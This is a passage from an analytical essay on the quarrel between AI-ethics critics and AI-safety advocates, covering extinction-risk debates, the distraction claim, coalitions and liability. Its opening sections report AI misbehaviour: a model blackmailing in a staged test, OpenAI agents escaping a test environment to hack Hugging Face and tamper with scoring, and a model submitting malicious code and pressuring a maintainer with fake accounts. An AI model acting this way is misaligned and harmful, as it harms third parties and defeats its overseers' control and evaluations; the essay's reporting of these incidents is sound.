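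The company, the executive and the affair were indeed fictional, which Tegmark did not mention in the clip. Anthropic disclosed this in its 2025 report, *Agentic Misalignment*, which described the scenario as contrived and said that Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use. The report also said that Claude resorted to blackmail more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was being tested. This is some evidence against the idea that the model was only continuing an obvious story, but it is not decisive because a model's written reasoning does not reliably show what drives its output.

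The question of fiction matters less when a model's output controls real systems. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity* summarizes OpenAI's account of a breach on 11 July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, two OpenAI models escaped a locked test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI took a week to realize what was happening. OpenAI also enlisted two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess part of the incident. According to the reports, the agents' main purpose was to tamper with the test's automatic scoring.

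The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident that month, which it described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). It was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. When it replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. That result is hard to reconcile with Bender's reading of the blackmail test, at least as a general account of such behaviour.

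In August, Bender and Hanna devoted an episode to the aftermath of the OpenAI breach. Their summary puts "cyber incident" in quotation marks and focuses on the claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the world was now in "the singularity", a supposed point at which AI progress escapes human control. They mocked the idea of "mathy maths combusting into consciousness". One can reject Altman's claim without playing down the breach. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) also disagree with him, but they note that Hugging Face confirmed the intrusion.

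Fortune reported in July that some other sceptics had gone further and called the incident a marketing stunt. A company staging a stunt would be unlikely to choose one in which it failed to notice its own product attacking another firm for a week. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the journalist Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, called such dismissals "invitations to stop thinking about AI". Higgins (2026) plays down the incident more carefully in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*. He writes that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, which followed a logical path to an outside server, and he blames journalists for accepting the industry's story about powerful agents. The behaviour he describes is close to reward hacking, which safety researchers have worried about for years, so his explanation does not make the incident less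 worrying.

These cases support Häggström's second premise, that capable systems may harm people while pursuing a goal, even though nobody asked them to. They provide little evidence about the first, because breaking into a company's servers is very far from defeating humanity.

### Companies, machines and blame

Maréchal's main objection to the panel was that talk of superintelligence attributes all agency to an imaginary future being and excuses the people who build, sell and profit from the technology. When people discuss nuclear weapons, she said, nobody supposes that the bombs make decisions. Hanna similarly said that Krueger was "displacing accountability" by talking about autonomous systems rather than the officials and managers who connect them to critical services.

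They are right about some of the language. After the OpenAI breach, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a widely shared account in which "secret AI civilizations" rose and fell inside the company. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called it dangerously misleading, as Marcus (2026) reports in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Patel's readers could easily forget that OpenAI ran the test. But Seth also said the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things", and that this showed a need for much better testing and containment.

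Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told OpenAI executives, months earlier, that nobody was monitoring new models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, wants the management replaced and the board held liable if it does nothing.

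Safety advocates draw much the same conclusion. Sanders was asking governments to restrain companies, and Krueger said the danger came from what the companies were trying to build. On the left, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, cited reports of AI's destructive power to argue that governments should "regulate aggressively". Bender noticed this overlap. She said Krueger sounded as if he was holding the companies accountable, and suspected that this was how he had won over Sanders. She objects that he holds them accountable for the wrong thing. Whether she is right depends on whether the danger is real, so the argument about blame cannot settle the dispute on its own.

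She also rejected the comparison with nuclear treaties because those restricted what governments themselves did, while an AI treaty would commit governments to regulating private companies. That difference is real but not in itself an obstacle to a treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed governments to phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, most of which private companies made.

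### TESCREAL and the future's claims on the present

The hosts also question where the fear of extinction comes from. In their notes to episode 56, Bender and Hanna wrote that the *AI 2027* scenario rests on "a foundation of TESCREAL nonsense". TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that these overlapping movements share members, money and a vision of technological utopia, and that they descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. In *Humor and Dread*, Torres (2026) announced talks with about fifteen academics and activists on founding an anti-TESCREAL institute.

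*The AI Con* says that longtermism has its "origins in the Anglo-American eugenics movement". The blogger Bentham's Bulldog says the book's only evidence is that the biologist Julian Huxley, who coined the word "transhumanism", was a eugenicist. The blogger replies that an idea's origin does not show it is false, and that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of contraception and abortion, also had a eugenicist founder.

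This is a sufficient reply to the claim about extinction, because Huxley's opinions have no bearing on whether an AI could escape control. The history may still be relevant to values. If a movement inherited the habit of ranking people by intelligence, outsiders have reason to look closely at whom it leaves out of its plans. Muldowney and Bender make a similar point about machine learning, which they trace through statistics to the eugenics of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. But every statistical method shares that history, including those that researchers use to measure discrimination.

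The hosts also make a moral argument. In episode 78, Bender mocked the number 10⁵⁸, Bostrom's estimate of how many lives the future could hold, most of them simulated on computers. If each of those lives counts as much as one today, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion billion billion, or 10⁻²⁷, would save 10³¹ lives on average, vastly more than the eight billion people now alive. By this arithmetic, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs almost any present need. Bender and Hanna write that longtermists therefore ignore present suffering, mostly in poorer countries, for the sake of "hypothetical threats of rogue algorithms".

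Bentham's Bulldog has two answers. The first is that effective altruists have funded charities that save about 50,000 lives a year, most of them in poor countries, so the movement as a whole does not ignore present suffering. This is a good answer to the charge of ignoring it, but leaves open how the movement should divide its money. The second is that extinction would also kill everyone in poor countries. A 1% chance of killing the eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million deaths on average, so even someone who gives no weight to the 10⁵⁸ possible future lives would have reason to act on a risk of that size. The disagreement is then about whether the risk is anywhere near 1%.

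### The distraction claim

If extinction risk were imaginary, any money or law-making devoted to it would be wasted. The distraction claim is that talk of extinction also takes attention, money and law-making away from present harms. Hanna said in episode 78 that it was "taking all the other oxygen out of the room".

Häggström explains why concern about extinction risk might not distract from present harms, even if AI safety and AI ethics compete for attention. If the total amount of attention were fixed, any attention one field gained would come from the other. But alarm about AI may also increase the total, and ethics may then gain attention too. Evidence is needed to determine which effect is larger.

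Hanna's main example was SB 1047, a California bill of 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to adopt safety plans and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. She said it had prevented other laws on discrimination, labour protections and the disclosure of copyrighted material and data. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. A bill against discrimination by automated decision tools failed in the same session, which fits her account, but she gave no evidence that SB 1047 was the cause. Her example is wrong about data, because Newsom also signed a law in September requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

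Bender's example was a series of nine forums on AI that Senator Chuck Schumer held in 2023. She said one of them was entirely about extinction risk. Hanna recalled that Schumer had asked participants for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to catastrophe. This refutes Sanders's statement that the Senate had not seriously discussed the threat. It is weak evidence of distraction, since other forums dealt with workers, elections, privacy and copyright.

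Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the best test so far of whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In every group, present harms worried people more than catastrophe did. With so many participants, the experiments would probably have detected a large drop in concern.

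Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". On the safety side, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further and said the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments cannot show that the claim is false, because a person who reads some headlines can worry about two things at once, whereas a legislature has limited days in its session and a foundation that funds one project has less money for another. A single survey also cannot show how years of coverage affect the news agenda.

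Häggström describes two earlier studies with similar results. In one experiment, people became more supportive of action on ethics problems after hearing about AI safety concerns. The other study tracked signs of attention and funding for AI ethics after the wave of extinction warnings in spring 2023, and found that both grew substantially during the rest of that year. Häggström cautions that the warnings may not have caused this growth, because much else changed in 2023, including the release of GPT-4.

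Warning about extinction may also be a poor way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they talk about extinction. If they are right, advocates on both sides have a practical reason to talk about present harms, and talk of extinction competes with those harms for attention less than the hosts fear.

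Regulators kept pursuing consumer harms in the summer and autumn of 2026, when the OpenAI breach and a public resignation from Anthropic brought extinction risk more attention than ever. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, a lawsuit Bender and Hanna listed as a "palate cleanser", and eight more state attorneys general followed in October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents as well as privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). That investigation, at least, covered both kinds of concern. This evidence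 is rough, because nobody can say how many cases regulators would have brought if extinction had received less attention, but it does not fit the simplest version of the distraction claim, in which one concern pushes the other out.

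## Ridicule, debate and working together

Bender and Hanna, who think extinction risk is imaginary, mostly mock the people who fear it. They seldom debate them and oppose joining them in supporting laws that both sides want.

### Why the hosts prefer ridicule

Bender and Hanna stated their method most openly in episode 56. Bender read out a passage in which Kokotajlo and his co-authors explain that they wrote *AI 2027* to make concrete predictions and have others disagree in public, so that anyone could check years later who had been right. Hanna took this as a familiar challenge, "debate me, bro". She asked what she was meant to do if every assumption was absurd, and said she did not want to debate. Bender answered that they were going to ridicule the authors, and that this was the purpose of the show.

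The hosts also discuss the method in 404 Media's interview *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)*, whose title uses the academic word for theory put into practice. They argue that ridicule helps keep the technology industry's claims in check. Their argument has some logic, since a debate gives both speakers equal standing and usually starts from a question that one of them has chosen, such as when superintelligence will arrive. Someone who thinks the question is a mistake makes a concession by accepting it.

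Bender is stricter when the subject is her own humanity. In an exchange with the journalist Robert Wright, she refused to argue with people who do not take it as given. The refusal fits her view that comparing brains to computers dehumanizes people, since a debate on whether humans also just predict words would call her own humanity into question. That is a reason to decline such a debate, but not one about whether an agent's code runs or whether a bill is well drafted. She does sometimes debate, as she did with Bubeck in 2025.

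The jokes often contain a real argument. *AI 2027* imagines a protest of 10,000 people against AI in Washington. Hanna, who has studied social movements, said this was small for that city, and recalled 300,000 people there at the height of the protests against the Iraq War. She also said that people protest about whatever is affecting their lives, such as jobs and the economy, and not about AI on its own. Later events fit her account fairly well, as voters mostly opposed data centres in particular places. In the November 2026 elections, 41 ballot measures across the United States dealt with data centres, and the technology journalist Brian Merchant (2026) reported in *A generative election* that all but one went against the data centres.

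Other jokes contain no argument. In episode 78, Bender, Hanna and their guest made fun of how Tegmark used his microphone. The format also lets the hosts cut an opponent off. Zeng Yi, another member of Sanders's panel, disagreed with Krueger and hoped that a superintelligence could learn compassion for weaker species. He had just begun a sentence about "the key point" when Bender stopped the clip and said she was tired of him, so listeners did not hear the point.

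Ridicule also fits badly with the hosts' wish to use failed predictions as evidence. Earlier in the same episode, while discussing Krueger's forecasts, Bender asked how to make policymakers see how many predictions by "these clowns" had failed. Maréchal thought such a record would probably persuade congressional staff. But compiling one requires concrete, dated predictions like those Kokotajlo and his co-authors had offered. The record would also be more convincing if the critics had published predictions of their own.

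### What critics say about the method

Some reviewers think *The AI Con* neglects objections. *New Scientist* called it one-sided, Raju could not explain why it does not mention the Nobel Prize for protein folding, and Bentham's Bulldog complained that it ignores reinforcement learning. Hughey (2025), in *‘The AI Con’ should be required reading on AI fears*, praised its 58 pages of source notes and called its case difficult to refute, though he admitted that he was already sceptical of AI and might be showing confirmation bias. Source notes do not show that the writers have considered the best replies to their claims, and the complaint about reinforcement learning is fair.

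Bentham's Bulldog, Raju and Kagan-Kans all responded to the hosts' book or papers, not to the podcast. In Kagan-Kans's article for Transformer, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and is often close to the safety side, criticized academics more generally. He said that scholars who keep to academic norms cannot take part in the conversation, because their work is out of date by the time they publish it. That may be fair to journals, but it does not apply to the podcast, since the hosts recorded episode 56 eighteen days after *AI 2027* appeared.

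Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at the University of Cambridge, has spent decades trying to discuss advanced AI with left-leaning intellectuals. He told Kagan-Kans that people regularly call him a useful idiot who runs interference for Big Tech. He did not say the hosts had done so. The accusation is hard to answer, because anyone who believes it can treat his next argument as more interference. But he understands why people are suspicious. He said newcomers see chief executives building a technology that they say might destroy the world, and conclude that the executives are either psychopaths or insincere.

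Hostility runs in the other direction too. Catherine Bracy writes in *The Critics are Right* that AI safety groups "seem to save their harshest critiques for us". Her organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 labour, civil rights and consumer groups in California.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways the two communities deal with each other. In "radical confrontation", one side tries to discredit the other. In "disengagement", people avoid the disagreement. In "compartmentalized coexistence", they share conferences and committees but talk past one another. In "critical bridging", they state their disagreements openly while looking for problems to work on together. The podcast combines radical confrontation with a refusal to debate that resembles disengagement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh grant that confrontation can expose hidden assumptions, as Hanna's remarks on protest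 did. They warn that it can also put off newcomers and people with mixed or uncertain views. This is plausible, but it is part of a conceptual model, and they did not measure it.

### The case for an alliance and the case against

The argument for working together is that the two sides can want the same law for different reasons. An outside auditor with access to a company's systems could check them for both discrimination and dangerous hacking skills. Transparency rules would help both a rejected job applicant and a researcher worried about loss of control.

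Tegmark hopes for a broader coalition. He told Sanders that a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", named after the senator and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, had emerged within five months. Bracy attended a conference in New Orleans where Tegmark's Future of Life Institute tried to build such a coalition. She had never met 97% of the people there, who included religious leaders, right-leaning influencers and parents whose children had been hurt or killed after using AI. Over two days they wrote a Pro-Human AI Declaration that called for both limits on corporate power and protection for families. Bracy thought it was less coherent than a political programme but gave the left something to build on.

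Maréchal said in episode 78 that people in progressive nonprofits often tell her they want to work with those who fear extinction and guide them towards caring about discrimination. They argue that the same policies would help with both. She replied that this was impossible because the extinction risk "is made up".

That reply does not settle the matter, because even if the risk is imaginary, a law against discrimination still reduces discrimination, and extra votes still help to pass it. Her argument does rule out lying to safety advocates to win those votes. But a coalition doesn't require lying, because its members can judge for themselves whether a law serves their own concerns.

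Her better argument was that effective altruists were funding congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, which gave people in Washington a motive to find the alliance sensible. She called the result the fallacy that "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". Hanna added that the two sides disagree about what is wrong with the companies. Tegmark wants to avoid superintelligence and keep "all the great upsides of AI". If the companies gave up superintelligence, he might be satisfied, but Hanna would still object to their wealth and political power, so an alliance could end as soon as one side got what it wanted.

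*The AI Con* includes a further objection, in a passage that Hughey quotes. The passage calls it "perverse" to ask people concerned with social justice to place their work under AI safety, and compares the request to colour-blind racism, in which powerful people avoid talking about race and so leave unjust institutions alone. It adds that to "join forces" would mean constantly fighting for the validity of one's own issues instead of working on them. Hughey attributes these words to the hosts, but the passage uses "me" in a book with two authors, so the hosts may be quoting someone else.

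The hosts mock the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) in the title of episode 89. Critics consider the bill, which deals with permits, a gift to the data-centre industry. The episode's notes also link to a report on a Democratic "brainstorm" about AI safety ahead of the 2028 election. The hosts complain that voters had just rejected data centres and that leading Democrats responded by moving closer to both the industry and AI safety groups.

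The worry about industry money has some basis. In *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire*, Gallagher (2026) put spending by the cryptocurrency and AI industries on the midterm elections at more than $520 million, and warned against letting companies that want to shape regulation fund safety initiatives. But the hosts' complaint groups together two different aims, since a person who wants to pause AI development has no obvious reason to want data centres built faster.

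Merchant has seen merit in both positions. In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, Merchant (2026) wrote in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* that AI would not exterminate humanity but that the fear might strengthen the movement against big technology companies. Less than two weeks later, Merchant (2026) argued in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* that the same story left Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". Both could be true, because fear of a product can lead governments to restrain the company that makes it or to treat that company as too important to restrain.

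### Developer liability as a test

The shared interest extends to developer liability, which makes a company pay for damage its system causes. The 2023 pause letter asked for a liability rule, and the Stochastic Parrots reply to the letter also held companies responsible for what they deploy.

Suppose a chatbot encourages a person's delusions and the person comes to harm. A liability rule would make the company pay for the harm instead of the family, which would give the company a reason to fix the product. The rule would also meet Maréchal's demand that people stop blaming machines, because a court would hold the company responsible.

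The safety case could start from the Hugging Face breach. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack another firm, but a rule covering damage done without instructions would still make OpenAI pay, giving it a reason to watch its tests more closely. One law could cover both the breach and the chatbot, and legislators could vote for it without having an opinion about superintelligence.

The two sides would start to disagree over the details. A law modelled on SB 1047, limited to the most expensive models and to catastrophic harm, would do nothing for a tenant whom a cheap screening program wrongly rejects. A law that covered only the businesses using a system would help the tenant but might miss a developer whose model escapes during a test. Liability also works badly for the worst outcomes, because nobody could sue after an extinction, and even a much smaller disaster could cost more than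 the company owns. Safety advocates therefore have reason to also want rules that apply before release, such as compulsory tests.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar difference in the research literature. AI ethics papers mainly treat governance as a way to assign liability and keep companies accountable, while safety papers more often deal with technical reliability. Some on the left doubt that new laws should come first. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) ask why anyone should panic when existing laws are available, and suspect that the AI companies' finances may be the real reason for talk of a slowdown. The state attorneys general who sued OpenAI are already testing existing law on consumer harms.

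People can check the warning in *The AI Con* against each bill. The warning was justified if negotiators drop the provisions on discrimination and keep only those on catastrophe. If both stay in, the ethics side has gained votes without changing its aims.

### The argument over the left

In early 2026 the dispute spread into an argument about the American left. Kagan-Kans built his article around a remark by Joshua Achiam of OpenAI that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-term future. He quoted four left-wing publications that describe language models as mere word predictors, and traced the idea largely to Bender. He compared this attitude to climate denial because, in his view, both use a debatable account of how something works to argue that it does not matter. He argued that if AI is fake, nobody needs a plan for it, and the left can wait for the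 bubble to burst.

The complaint had a precedent on the left. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, about an article in the socialist magazine, says that the left "isn't seriously engaging with AI" and so gives up a chance to shape it. The writer's left-wing friends had replied that capitalism was the real misaligned superintelligence, but the writer did not find this reassuring.

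Merchant replied to Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed to polls showing more Americans worried than enthusiastic, local campaigns against data centres, laws in New York, Colorado and California, and public support for striking actors and screenwriters in 2023. He conceded that left-liberals could not take all the credit, because AI executives had themselves done much to alarm people. He suspected that those who accuse the left of ignorance want to change the terms of the debate. Aftermath, a website that sided with him, repeated his view that most of this conversation serves as advertising.

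Kagan-Kans and Merchant were partly answering different questions. Kagan-Kans asked whether left-wing intellectuals understand the technology, and Merchant asked whether the public shares the left's concerns. The November votes on data centres support Merchant's answer, though people can vote against a data centre without being on the left. The votes are not evidence against Kagan-Kans's view, because a movement can win votes while misjudging what AI can do. But his evidence is selective. A few quotations per magazine cannot represent a whole movement, and he exempted many politicians, including Sanders.

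Bracy mostly agreed with Kagan-Kans, but for a different reason. She said it does not matter politically whether AGI is near, because AI is already changing society. A movement that calls the technology unimportant cannot ask voters to care about it. She thought the left had failed to reach people because it talks about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism" while conservatives talk about children, relationships and the dignity of work.

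This criticism is harder for Bender and Hanna to answer than Kagan-Kans's because it does not depend on any forecast and comes from an advocate who shares many of their aims. They could fairly reply that they call the harms important and only the promises fake. But a listener who hears week after week that the systems are ridiculous may not separate those two claims.

Critics of AI have other ways to make their case. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects, as the hosts do in episode 56, to people who treat superintelligence as inevitable. It defines its opponents' terms and quotes their writing.

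### How rarely the two fields collaborate

Roytburg and Miller's figure of 83.1% for co-authorship within a single field depends on how they sorted papers and people. They searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and kept the 6,442 that contained at least one term and that a language model then judged relevant. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed according to those terms, and dropped everyone with only one paper.

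They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties were with other ethics researchers. These percentages are consistent with the overall figure if ties between the fields count towards both fields' totals but only once towards the overall total. Let *a* be the number of ties within safety, *b* the number within ethics and *c* the number between them. Then *a*/(*a* + *c*) = 0.735 and *b*/(*b* + *c*) = 0.682, so (*a* + *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*) = 0.831, the overall figure.

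The percentages are therefore consistent with every author belonging to one field or the other, but 51% of the authors in the network were mixed. Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left the mixed authors out of the calculation or to have assigned each one to the nearer field. If they left them out, the 83.1% excludes the researchers most likely to work across the divide.

Their other tests suggest a real but smaller separation. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random. They also stress that a few people connect the fields, because 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. But the share was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network rather than the split between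 ethics and safety.

Co-authorship also doesn't measure hostility or whether researchers read one another's work. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with randomized versions of itself, not with other pairs of research fields, so their study can't show whether ethics and safety are unusually far apart. Many safety papers cover topics, such as unreliable performance on unfamiliar data, that have little to do with the quarrel between Bender and Tegmark.

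### Bridging proposals and a middle position

Roytburg and Miller want the fields to build shared tests, such as one that checks whether a model both resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. They also propose joint conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together.

In March 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommended that the two fields work on "bridging problems", questions both already study, without first reconciling their values. One of the two researchers read the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers, about half from each field, and sorted them by the risks they discuss. Management by algorithm and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions came up almost entirely in ethics papers, while self-improving systems and collusion between AI agents came up almost entirely in safety papers. The shared subjects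 included explaining what models do, the secrecy of training data, malicious use, weak governance and unreliable benchmarks.

The hosts would have the most to offer on benchmarks. They have long warned that a high test score does not show success at real work. Safety researchers also worry about inflated scores, because they need to know what a model can do before its developer releases it. Papers in the two fields have also grown more alike in wording, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may explain part of this by making all scientific prose more uniform.

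In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a middle position on AI itself, rejecting both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. Unlike the hosts, they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organisations than on what the systems can do, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

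They therefore want to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is safer whether the cause is a careless supplier, a criminal or an uncontrolled AI agent. Bender and Tegmark could both support paying for that, though Tegmark would not think it enough, because it would not protect people from extinction.
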